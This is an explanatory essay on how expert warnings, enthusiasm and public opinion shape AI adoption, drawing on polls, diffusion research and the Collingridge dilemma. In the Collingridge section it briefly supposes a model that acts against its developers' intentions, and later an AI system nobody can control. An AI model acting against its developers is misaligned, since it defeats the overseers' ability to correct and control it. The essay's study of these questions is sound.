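# Enthusiasm, expert warnings and public opinion in the adoption of AI

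## What has to happen for a warning about a new technology to matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field, and now the industry, of building computer systems that do things people need intelligence for, such as answering questions, writing and programming. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, a program like ChatGPT or Gemini that replies to requests in ordinary language. Each chatbot runs on a model, and the most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

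Developers train a frontier model instead of writing out its behaviour as rules. They start with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, run enormous amounts of text through it, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers until the network predicts the text well. Further training rewards the answers and actions they want. Developers can test what the resulting model does in a given situation, and researchers can trace some of the internal patterns behind particular answers. But no one can yet fully explain from the numbers why the model did one thing and not another, or confidently predict what it will do in an untested situation.

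Adoption means that people, firms and governments take up a technology, and it is measured by use, not approval. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that more people expected AI to harm society than to benefit it, yet about half used a chatbot. Enthusiasm, meaning favourable expectation, may well drive investors or company leaders, but the claim that it drives adoption among the American public needs evidence.

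### Four steps

An early warning is a public statement by someone with relevant expertise that a technology may cause serious harm, made when few people yet accept that the harm is real. For the warning to matter, people who could do something about the danger have to hear it, believe it and act on it, and their action has to change the outcome from what it would have been if they had ignored the warning.

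People can hear a warning, and even do what it recommends, without believing it. Rogers (2003), explaining in *Diffusion of Innovations* why good ideas often spread slowly, describes a health worker in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas who spent two years urging some two hundred families to boil their drinking water. The health worker visited every home several times, and 21 families at least fifteen times each, but only eleven families took up boiling. One woman who refused asked how creatures too small to see or feel could hurt a grown person. Another villager knew nothing about germs but boiled water every morning because local custom forbade raw water to the sick.

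Evidence that citrus prevents scurvy existed for almost two centuries before the British Navy acted on it. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died by the halfway point. James Lind, a naval physician, cured scurvy patients with oranges and lemons in 1747. The Navy adopted citrus in 1795, and the disease disappeared from its ships at once. Rogers attributes the delay to competing remedies that had their own supporters and to Lind's low standing in the profession. It is hard to tell from this whether the Admiralty disbelieved the results or hardly noticed them. This is a general difficulty with historical cases, because inaction looks much the same from outside whichever step failed.

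A safety law can pass well before it has much effect, as happened with seat belts in the US. A 1966 law required belts in all new cars, but wearing them remained voluntary. In 1974 another federal law required a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress reversed the law. Many states made wearing a belt compulsory only in the late 1980s, some twenty years after the first law.

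Each step therefore needs its own evidence. Press coverage shows that a warning reached people. Measuring belief requires either a poll that repeats the same question in the same words at several dates, or a survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers. Neither measures salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and still vote based on grocery prices. A law or a changed company policy shows action. The effect on the outcome is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that action. Researchers have to approximate it, for instance by using a country that did not adopt the rule as a comparison.

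In the United States, experts often deliver their warnings at congressional hearings, where a House or Senate committee takes statements from witnesses and questions them, usually in public. The committee's majority chooses most of the witnesses. Committees can compel people to testify or hand over documents, and they put answers on a record that journalists, agencies and courts can use later. A hearing cannot make law. To become law, a bill has to pass both chambers and then get the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills never leave committee. Testimony is therefore good evidence that legislators had the chance to hear a warning, but it is weak evidence that they believed it and does not show that they acted on it.

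### How technologies spread

Adoption continues while a warning goes through these steps. The total number of people who have adopted a successful new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as fewer people are left to adopt it. The classic case is hybrid seed corn in two Iowa farming communities, which the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied in the 1940s. In 1933, after five years, 10% of the farmers were planting it. Three years later, 40% were. By 1941, all but two of the 259 farmers had adopted it.

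The steep part of the adoption curve comes from imitation. Iowa farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman but were persuaded mostly by neighbours. Rogers says adoption usually takes off at 10 to 20%, when there are enough users for their friends and neighbours to see the results. He dates this threshold to 1935 for the corn and judges that nobody could have stopped the spread after that, though nobody seems to have tried.

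Rogers also reports that most people judge a new thing by what others like themselves tell them, and only a minority by scientific studies of its consequences. This puts early warnings at a disadvantage, since experts mostly have studies to offer. Satisfied users can recommend a product to their neighbours before anyone has suffered the harm that experts warn about.

*New directions for diffusion of innovations research* (Dearing and Singhal, 2020) limits the S-curve to innovations that have real consequences for the adopter and that people take up voluntarily. An employer who requires staff to use an AI tool, or a search company that places an AI summary above its results, has made part of the decision for the user. Dearing's short guide *Diffusion of innovations*, which shares its title with Rogers's book, notes that the curve more often stays flat, because the people others look to for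 advice ignore the innovation or reject it. This gives officials a defensible reason to disregard very early warnings, because many of them will concern products that are going to fail anyway.

### What three years of delay would mean for chatbots

Chatbot use in the United States is past the take-off range. Pew found that 33% of adults used chatbots in summer 2024 and 49% in February 2026. The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, on which the odds of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow at a constant rate.

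- In summer 2024 the odds were 0.33 / 0.67 = 0.493.
- In February 2026 they were 0.49 / 0.51 = 0.961.
- The odds therefore grew by a factor of 1.95. The natural logarithm of 1.95 is 0.668, and dividing by 1.5 years gives a growth rate of 0.445, or about 0.45 a year.
- Three years after summer 2024 the odds would be 0.493 × e^(0.445 × 3) = 1.87.
- Odds of 1.87 correspond to a share of 1.87 / 2.87, or about 65%.

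If a warning in summer 2024 had led to a rule three years later, the share of adults using chatbots would have grown from a third to about two-thirds while legislators worked. A rule that took one year would have arrived when 43% of adults used chatbots, and one that took five years when 82% did. The effect of a delay also depends on how many adults already use them. At this growth rate, a year's delay adds about five percentage points when use is at 10%, and about eleven when it is at 50%.

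This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Two data points fix a logistic curve exactly, so they cannot test whether the curve fits. The calculation also assumes that everyone will eventually use chatbots; with a ceiling of 70%, the three-year figure drops to about 60%. Pew also changed its question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one, so some of the sixteen-point rise may come from that change. Use is a rough guide to dependence, because about half of the 2026 users did not use a chatbot daily.

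The same calculation for Iowa's corn between 1933 and 1936 gives a growth rate of about 0.6 a year. Two farming communities are not closely comparable to a whole country, but the result gives some reason to doubt that nothing has ever spread as fast as AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if delay does the least harm at the bottom of the curve, it is hard to act that early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now named after him. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

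A technology becomes harder to change through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, jobs and habits adjust to it until changing it means changing them too. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds a political reason. The benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to particular people and firms, while the harms tend to come late and be spread thinly across everyone, so a constituency for the technology forms before one for restraint. In terms of the four steps, people find it hard to believe a warning when it comes early and hard to act on it when it comes late.

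Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, criticize three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who holds power. The dilemma assumes that a technology moves in a straight line from laboratory to market while politicians try to steer it from outside. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much modern research pursues practical purposes from the start, so outsiders can debate those purposes before anyone knows the consequences, and that researchers themselves help steer the technology. They also object, fairly, that Collingridge never says precisely what counts as early or late.

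The historical record is a more damaging objection, at least to the strong version of the claim, that control always comes too soon or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the United States and other industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control since the 1970s. People can know a technology's dangers even when the technology itself is unfamiliar. A new kind of engine, for example, still gives off pollutants that chemists already understand. In civil aviation, the ways a complex system might fail are hard to foresee, but a limited number of competent operators build in many layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Growth can even help the case for control. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up, and the number of cars made the argument easier to win. But regulators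 can catch up like this only where the damage is gradual and reversible, and some of the gravest warnings about AI are of damage that would be sudden or irreversible.

Collingridge did not think the position hopeless. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo, keeping alternatives alive, and being wary of technologies with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI meets only some of these criteria. A user can drop a chatbot in an afternoon, but the data centres behind it take years and billions of dollars to build. Collingridge also distrusted any field dominated by a few experts. In one case, a leading authority's findings led to an erroneous safe limit for exposure to lead, which was then a petrol additive. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explains how to identify the people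 a technology affects or how to give them real influence. Liebert and Schmidt worry that applying the criteria strictly could stop new technologies altogether.

AI is among the hard cases in the classification that *Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes. The term covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at "AI" can easily catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The article also finds that the slowest and most bitter environmental disputes arose over newly identified mechanisms of harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, and that a new mechanism predicts trouble better than a new technology does. Warnings about AI involve both old and new mechanisms of harm. Fraud with a cloned voice is an old crime committed with a new tool, and legislators can picture it. A model that acts against its developers' intentions is a new mechanism, and if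 the environmental disputes are any guide, people will argue for a long time about whether the danger is real before they discuss what to do about it.

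## Is the public enthusiastic about AI?

The US public is mostly not enthusiastic about AI, and is less enthusiastic than it was in 2021. The best evidence is a poll by the Pew Research Center, which takes no positions on policy. Once a year, Pew asks a random sample of US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 people took part. The last four columns show the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

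| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Aug 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

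The 2026 figures for all adults have a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes in the national total since 2023 could be chance. The wording changed once, after 2021, when interviewers explained what "artificial intelligence computer programs" were before asking about them (Pew Research Center, 2026, question-by-question results). Pew dropped the explanation in 2022, and the answers hardly changed. The big jump came later, between two rounds with identical wording.

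### Why concern jumped in 2023, and why the young moved last

Almost the whole rise in concern happened in less than eight months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before Pew's December survey, and most people had not yet tried it by then. Americans hearing more about AI does not seem to explain the rise. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose only from 26% to 33%. In December 2022, those people were less concerned (31%) than people who had heard "a little" (39%). If seven in every hundred adults had moved from "a little" to "a lot" and taken on the attitudes of their new group, total concern would have fallen by about half a percentage point.

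Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little. So what people heard or saw for themselves must have changed. In those months, millions of people tried a chatbot, AI dominated technology coverage, and several famous researchers publicly warned of catastrophe. Pew's question cannot separate these influences.

Concern also jumped among adults under 30 in 2023, and it rose another 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The national figure has been flat since 2023 even though concern moved in opposite directions in these two age groups.

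Worry about jobs is the most likely reason for the late rise in concern among young people. In 2024 and again in 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. The share saying yes rose by 12 points among under-30s, from 61% to 73%, by 8 among people aged 30 to 49, by 5 among those 65 and over, and by 3 among those 50 to 64. Changes in general concern followed the same order. It rose by 16 points among under-30s and by 4 among people aged 30 to 49, stayed level among those 65 and over, and fell by 9 among those 50 to 64. This match is only suggestive, because four groups would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, and each group's figures are less precise than the national ones. Jobs also cannot be the only reason, since people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more pessimistic about jobs but less concerned overall.

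Still, young people have a specific reason to worry. In Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 52% of corporate leaders and 60% of investors said the most likely effect of AI on the workforce was fewer entry-level positions. Personal disappointment with AI explains less of young people's worry. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that in a January 2026 poll of voters, 45% of those under 30 said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them. Among all voters, 26% said it had helped them, 20% said it had harmed them, and most said it had not made much difference.

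### Pace and trust

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% were not sure. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive.

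In the same survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly, the same as in 2024. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the president as much as the regulation of AI. The parties agreed about companies in 2024, but 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans now distrust them.

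Concern about AI itself, by contrast, was nearly equal in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported concern among 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in June 2025.

### Who is enthusiastic

People who work on AI are far more hopeful about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by Pew Research Center in April 2025, compares the two groups' answers to the same questions. Pew surveyed 5,410 members of the U.S. public in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had been authors or presenters at one or more of 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were also more likely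 to be more excited than concerned about AI (47% to 11%) and to expect it to benefit them personally (76% to 24%).

There is no census of AI experts, so Pew could not weight the sample, and its results describe only the people who replied. Experts also have reasons to think well of a field in which they have built their careers. Among those surveyed, 63% of men were optimistic, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 50%, still nearly three times the public's. The survey is also two years old, and much has happened in AI since then.

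Experts worried slightly more than the public about false information from AI (70% were highly concerned, compared with 66%), and 56% of experts feared that government regulation would not go far enough. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in industry. The experts and the public disagreed mainly about jobs, with 56% of the public but only a quarter of the experts highly concerned about people losing them.

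This complicates the picture of experts trying to restrain an eager public. The typical expert in Pew's sample was keener on AI than the typical American, and only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, although people who are excited about AI can still issue grave warnings about it. Americans are more worried than the experts, but they also expect AI to be used less at work. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data from Stanford University's AI institute, the median expert on one forecasting panel thought that generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) would assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

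Company leaders are more enthusiastic still. Just Capital, a non-profit organisation that surveys opinion on corporate behaviour, questioned 105 executives and board members in April 2026. Of these, 90% expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, and 98% expected it to be good for their own company. Of about 100 professional investors, 76% expected a net benefit to society, down from 94% in January 2026 and 80% in autumn 2025. With groups this small, chance alone could shift the figures by six to eight points. The respondents are also not a random sample, because Just Capital found them through firms that supply business experts. The benefits investors expect are mostly economic. While 96% foresaw a good effect on innovation, 78% thought AI would worsen social division and inequality.

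Just Capital also reports that 70% of the American *public* expects a net positive effect, which seems incompatible with Pew's 16%. Part of the gap arises because Just Capital's pollsters excluded anyone who neither used AI nor had any interest in it, about one adult in five. But even if every excluded person were a pessimist, optimists would still make up 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%, of all adults. Pew's respondents could also decline to take a side: 31% said "equally positive and negative" and 13% were not sure. If Just Capital's respondents could not do so, nine in ten of Pew's undecided people would still have to choose the positive side to raise 16% to 56%, which is hard to believe. The shorter horizon (five years instead of 20) and a questionnaire largely about business may explain some of the remaining difference. Pew's figure deserves more weight as a description of all American adults, because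 Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses and does not screen out the uninterested.

Among the public, enthusiasm for AI rises with income and, on some questions, differs by party. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters had an unfavourable view of AI, but 54% of those in households earning $100,000 or more and 53% of Republicans had a favourable one.

### Countries where optimism prevails

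Americans were among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in the first half of 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned (*How People Around the World View AI*). About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. Even where concern was low, no more than three in ten people were mainly excited. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that "equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries.

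The polling company Ipsos found more positive attitudes, in results that Stanford HAI reproduces. It surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately. AI products made 53% of people excited and 52% nervous, so some people must have agreed with both statements. In Pew's survey, such people have to choose one or go in the middle category. Excitement in the Ipsos survey was highest in Indonesia and in China, which Pew did not survey, and fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, more people were also excited than nervous.

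Some of this optimism may come from the sample. Ipsos works mostly online. Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies contain too many young, urban and educated people, although its warning is about a different survey in the same chapter. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Brazil and seven other countries.

Trust in government probably explains some of the real difference. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share in the survey. Pew found that individuals who are more enthusiastic about AI also tend to trust their own country more to regulate it. South Korea doesn't fit this pattern well, since it had the lowest concern in Pew's survey but only 46% of South Koreans in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI.

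Awareness is harder to interpret. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, so some of the mild answers from poorer countries may reflect unfamiliarity with it. Within many countries, the people who have heard most are the most excited. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This is probably because young people and heavy internet users both hear more about AI and like it more to begin with, rather than because hearing more makes people keener. In the United States, the share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and concern rose too. The United States is also becoming an exception to the age pattern. By 2026 young Americans were about as worried as older ones, whereas in Greece Poushter and colleagues found that 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned,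 compared with only 18% of those under 35.

### What such polls can and cannot show

The same public can appear more or less concerned about AI depending on the choices a poll offers. Pew's figure of 52% concerned comes from a question with a middle option, which 37% of respondents chose. If Pew removed that option and those respondents divided evenly, concern would be about 70%. If they divided in the same proportion as everyone else, it would be 85%.

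Wording that offers a trade-off can change answers just as much. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Six weeks later, another Fox poll asked about the pace of AI without giving a reason for or against speed. Six in ten said it was too fast and one in three said it was about right, according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026). So perhaps a fifth of voters do not think AI is moving too fast but still choose caution when they have to pick.

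Voters could easily favor a careful approach in the Fox poll because "careful" is an attractive word and the question mentioned no drawbacks, such as a delayed medicine or a lost contract. The question did give them a reason to want speed, which was rivalry with China. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. If the same is true of voters, at least 23% (43 + 80 − 100) wanted both American leadership and a careful approach, and they may think the two are compatible. The Fox result is good evidence that the China argument does not by itself persuade most voters to prefer speed, but it doesn't show much about whether they would support a particular law that slowed AI down.

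Wording the trade-off differently produces a different majority. Ipsos and Google asked people whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports the results for 21 countries. In the United States, 53% chose the advances and 44% chose the protection. In both this poll and Fox's, more people chose the option that was described more appealingly, so an advocate of speed could quote this poll as fairly as an advocate of caution could quote Fox's.

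Many of these opinions are also weakly held. When the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic project, asked Americans in 2025 whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, about a third chose the "not sure" option. Another 41% said "not far enough" and 27% "too far", compared with 58% and 21% on a similar Pew question in 2024. More people favoured stricter rules in both surveys, but the margin fell from 37 points to 14. People are also unsure about particular effects. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* from early 2026, 26% did not know how AI would affect household utility bills. General questions about AI also cover uses that people judge very differently. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2023, since updated) reports that 44% of adults expected AI to improve medical care and 19% expected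 it to do damage, almost the reverse of what people expected for society as a whole.

None of these questions measures how much AI matters to people. A respondent who is "more concerned than excited" about AI may feel little of either. One way to measure an issue's importance is to let people name their own priorities. AP-NORC's *2026*, a December 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans to name up to five issues the government should work on. About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care.

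AI ranks higher among public concerns when pollsters ask about it by name. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. In the United States, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. It is unclear how far these results conflict with AP-NORC's, because a person who fears losing work to AI may well answer an open question with "jobs", which the pollster will count as an economic worry.

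## Why do people take up a technology they say they distrust?

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults concerned about AI has stayed at about half since 2023, while the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled. In 2023, 18% had used it, rising to 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. In February 2026, 44% used it, though a change in the question makes the last increase less certain. By then, 24% of adults used a chatbot every day, and 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

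Groups that are more pessimistic about AI do not always use it less. Among adults under 50, 63% use chatbots, compared with about four in ten of those aged 50 to 64 and about a quarter of those 65 and over. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, more than the 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and the 37% of those 50 and over. Women are about twice as likely to expect AI to harm them personally as to benefit them (33% to 17%), while men are evenly split. But Pew Research Center reports that women's use has risen faster than men's, closing an 11-point gap since 2024, although men are still more likely to use chatbots daily.

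Attitudes do seem to have some effect on use. Asian Americans are the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's survey that more often expects AI to help than harm them (41% to 20%), and seven in ten use chatbots, compared with about half or fewer in the other groups.

### Use at work

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In mid-2023, 21% used it at least a few times a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

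Official figures for businesses are much lower. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of firms said in early May that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 37% among firms with 250 or more employees and about 14% in retail. Much of the gap between firms and employees exists because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but 32% did when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

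Comparisons over time need care because the Census Bureau changed its question that month. It had asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about "any business function", which includes a manager's emails. Under the old wording, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11% and falling in November 2025. Most of the rise from 11% to 32% must come from the new question. Among employees, however, the slowdown did not last. Gallup's broadest figure was 45% in the third quarter of 2025, according to HR Dive, and has risen eight points since. Among firms, use rose between December and May only in those with at least 20 employees.

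Many people can also use a technology without making it central to their work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. The graduates are hardly typical owners, but even among them, only 15% had fully built AI into their core operations, though 86% used it.

### Private gains and shared harms

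Many people who use chatbots find them useful. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so those figures are equivalent to about 61% and 10% of users. The benefit is practical, and few people said chatbots affected their happiness or relationships either way.

People can find a tool useful while being very pessimistic about where the technology is going. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, reported in the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These views are easier to reconcile if the user gets the benefit of a technology whose harm is shared by everyone, though the post treats the combination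 as a puzzle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person's use of a chatbot is worth $200 a year to them and does $300 of damage, spread evenly over 250 million adults. If everyone uses one, each person gains $200 and loses $300, leaving them $100 worse off than if nobody did. But someone who gives it up alone loses $200 and avoids about a ten-thousandth of a cent of damage. So a person can use a chatbot every day and vote for a law against chatbots without being inconsistent.

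More Americans expect AI to harm them personally than to benefit them, which seems to count against this explanation. But much of that harm would come from other people's use of AI. A young office worker who fears that employers will stop hiring juniors gains nothing by avoiding ChatGPT, and may become harder to employ.

Privacy is different, because people can protect some of their data by not using AI. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Among people who do not use chatbots, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, followed by privacy and accuracy. However, Pew offered only five reasons, and objection to AI's effect on society was not among them, so the survey does not show how many people abstain on principle. Distrust may still be slowing adoption. Only 21% of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot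 in the next year. If all of them did, about 60% of adults would be users, which matches the projection from a logistic curve through Pew's two figures.

At work, AI's benefits to employees are easier to find than its benefits to employers. Gallup reports that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had improved their productivity. But *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 89% saw no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years (results given in a Japanese report, @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026). Employees may be overestimating their gains, and they may also be keeping some of them for themselves. In a survey of small-business workers reported in MH&L News's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 28% said they used the time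 AI saved to avoid overtime and 23% to take breaks or do personal tasks. Workers have good reason to like a tool that shortens their day, even if the firm's output stays the same.

### Defaults and employers

Reading AI search summaries is the most common form of AI use in Pew's survey and the one people choose least, because search companies show the summaries without being asked. Sixty percent of adults read them, more than use chatbots, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. The 60% reflects the companies' decision at least as much as the public's, so it would be a mistake to count it as approval.

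Employers have a similar influence, but it is harder to measure. In organisations that have introduced AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but this comparison can't establish that, because managers probably encourage AI most where it is most useful. Technology companies, where 44% of employees use AI daily, presumably have many such managers.

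Some evidence also suggests that employers are not forcing AI on a reluctant workforce. Among the small-business workers, 19% said employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% said the organisation had. Most respondents chose neither answer, and the survey's sponsor, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, promotes AI training for small firms. But Gallup's findings are consistent with these results. According to HR Dive, Gallup concluded in 2025 that some employees were using personal AI tools or did not know their employer had an AI strategy. Even in August 2026, only 26% of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Workers who take up AI unprompted may still feel pressure from colleagues who finish their work sooner.

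### Why people fear some risks more than others

Psychologists and engineers have studied since the 1960s why people accept some dangers and fear others. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the answer from behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, driving, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the benefits in dollars. Starr concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times as great when they choose them as when others impose them, and that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. On Starr's account, it is ordinary for people to accept the risks of asking a chatbot for help, which they choose to do, while resenting the risk of losing a job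 to someone else's AI system, which is imposed on them.

However, when Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked Starr's analysis in *Revealed Preferences*, they found that the results depended heavily on how they handled the data. Starr also counted only deaths. More basically, the method assumes that people accept whatever they have put up with. For AI, that acceptance is what needs to be shown, because most Americans live with the technology and also say it is advancing too quickly.

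*Perception of Risk* (1987) reviews studies in which Paul Slovic and other psychologists asked volunteers to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether people choose the exposure, whether the harm is delayed and whether it could kill many at once. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Whether people chose the exposure mattered, as Starr had thought, but so did control, fairness and the possibility of catastrophe.

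Nuclear power and medical X-rays both expose people to radiation, but members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies and X-rays 22nd. Experts on risk, whose judgements followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked X-rays seventh and nuclear power 20th. A chatbot is more like an X-ray, since a person asks for it and gets something useful at once. An AI system that nobody can control has nearly every quality that made nuclear power frightening. This comparison is an inference from decades-old ratings of other technologies, but it would explain how the same person can use one kind of AI and dread another.

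If so, getting used to a product should make people more comfortable with that product but not much more comfortable with AI in general. The evidence roughly fits this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, finds that practical experience with an application usually makes people more positive about it, though familiarity with the task that AI takes over may make them less positive. Concern about AI in general is far higher than in 2022, even though many more Americans have used it.

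Across many hazards, people who think something is beneficial also tend to think it is safe, which seems at odds with taking up a technology they distrust. In reality, risk and benefit more often rise together, because people rarely keep things that are both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose that people base both judgements on a single overall feeling about the thing. In one experiment, participants judged under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. In another, participants received information meant to make a technology such as nuclear power seem better or worse. Those told only that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks as well, though they had learned nothing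 about the risks.

If Americans had a single feeling about AI, satisfied users would worry about it less. Asian Americans fit that prediction, but people under 30 do not. Perhaps many people feel one way about the program on their phone and another way about "AI". The two feelings can't be entirely separate, because Pew found that chatbots were the most common first association with the word, well ahead of robots and science fiction.

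### Do people use AI because they do not understand it?

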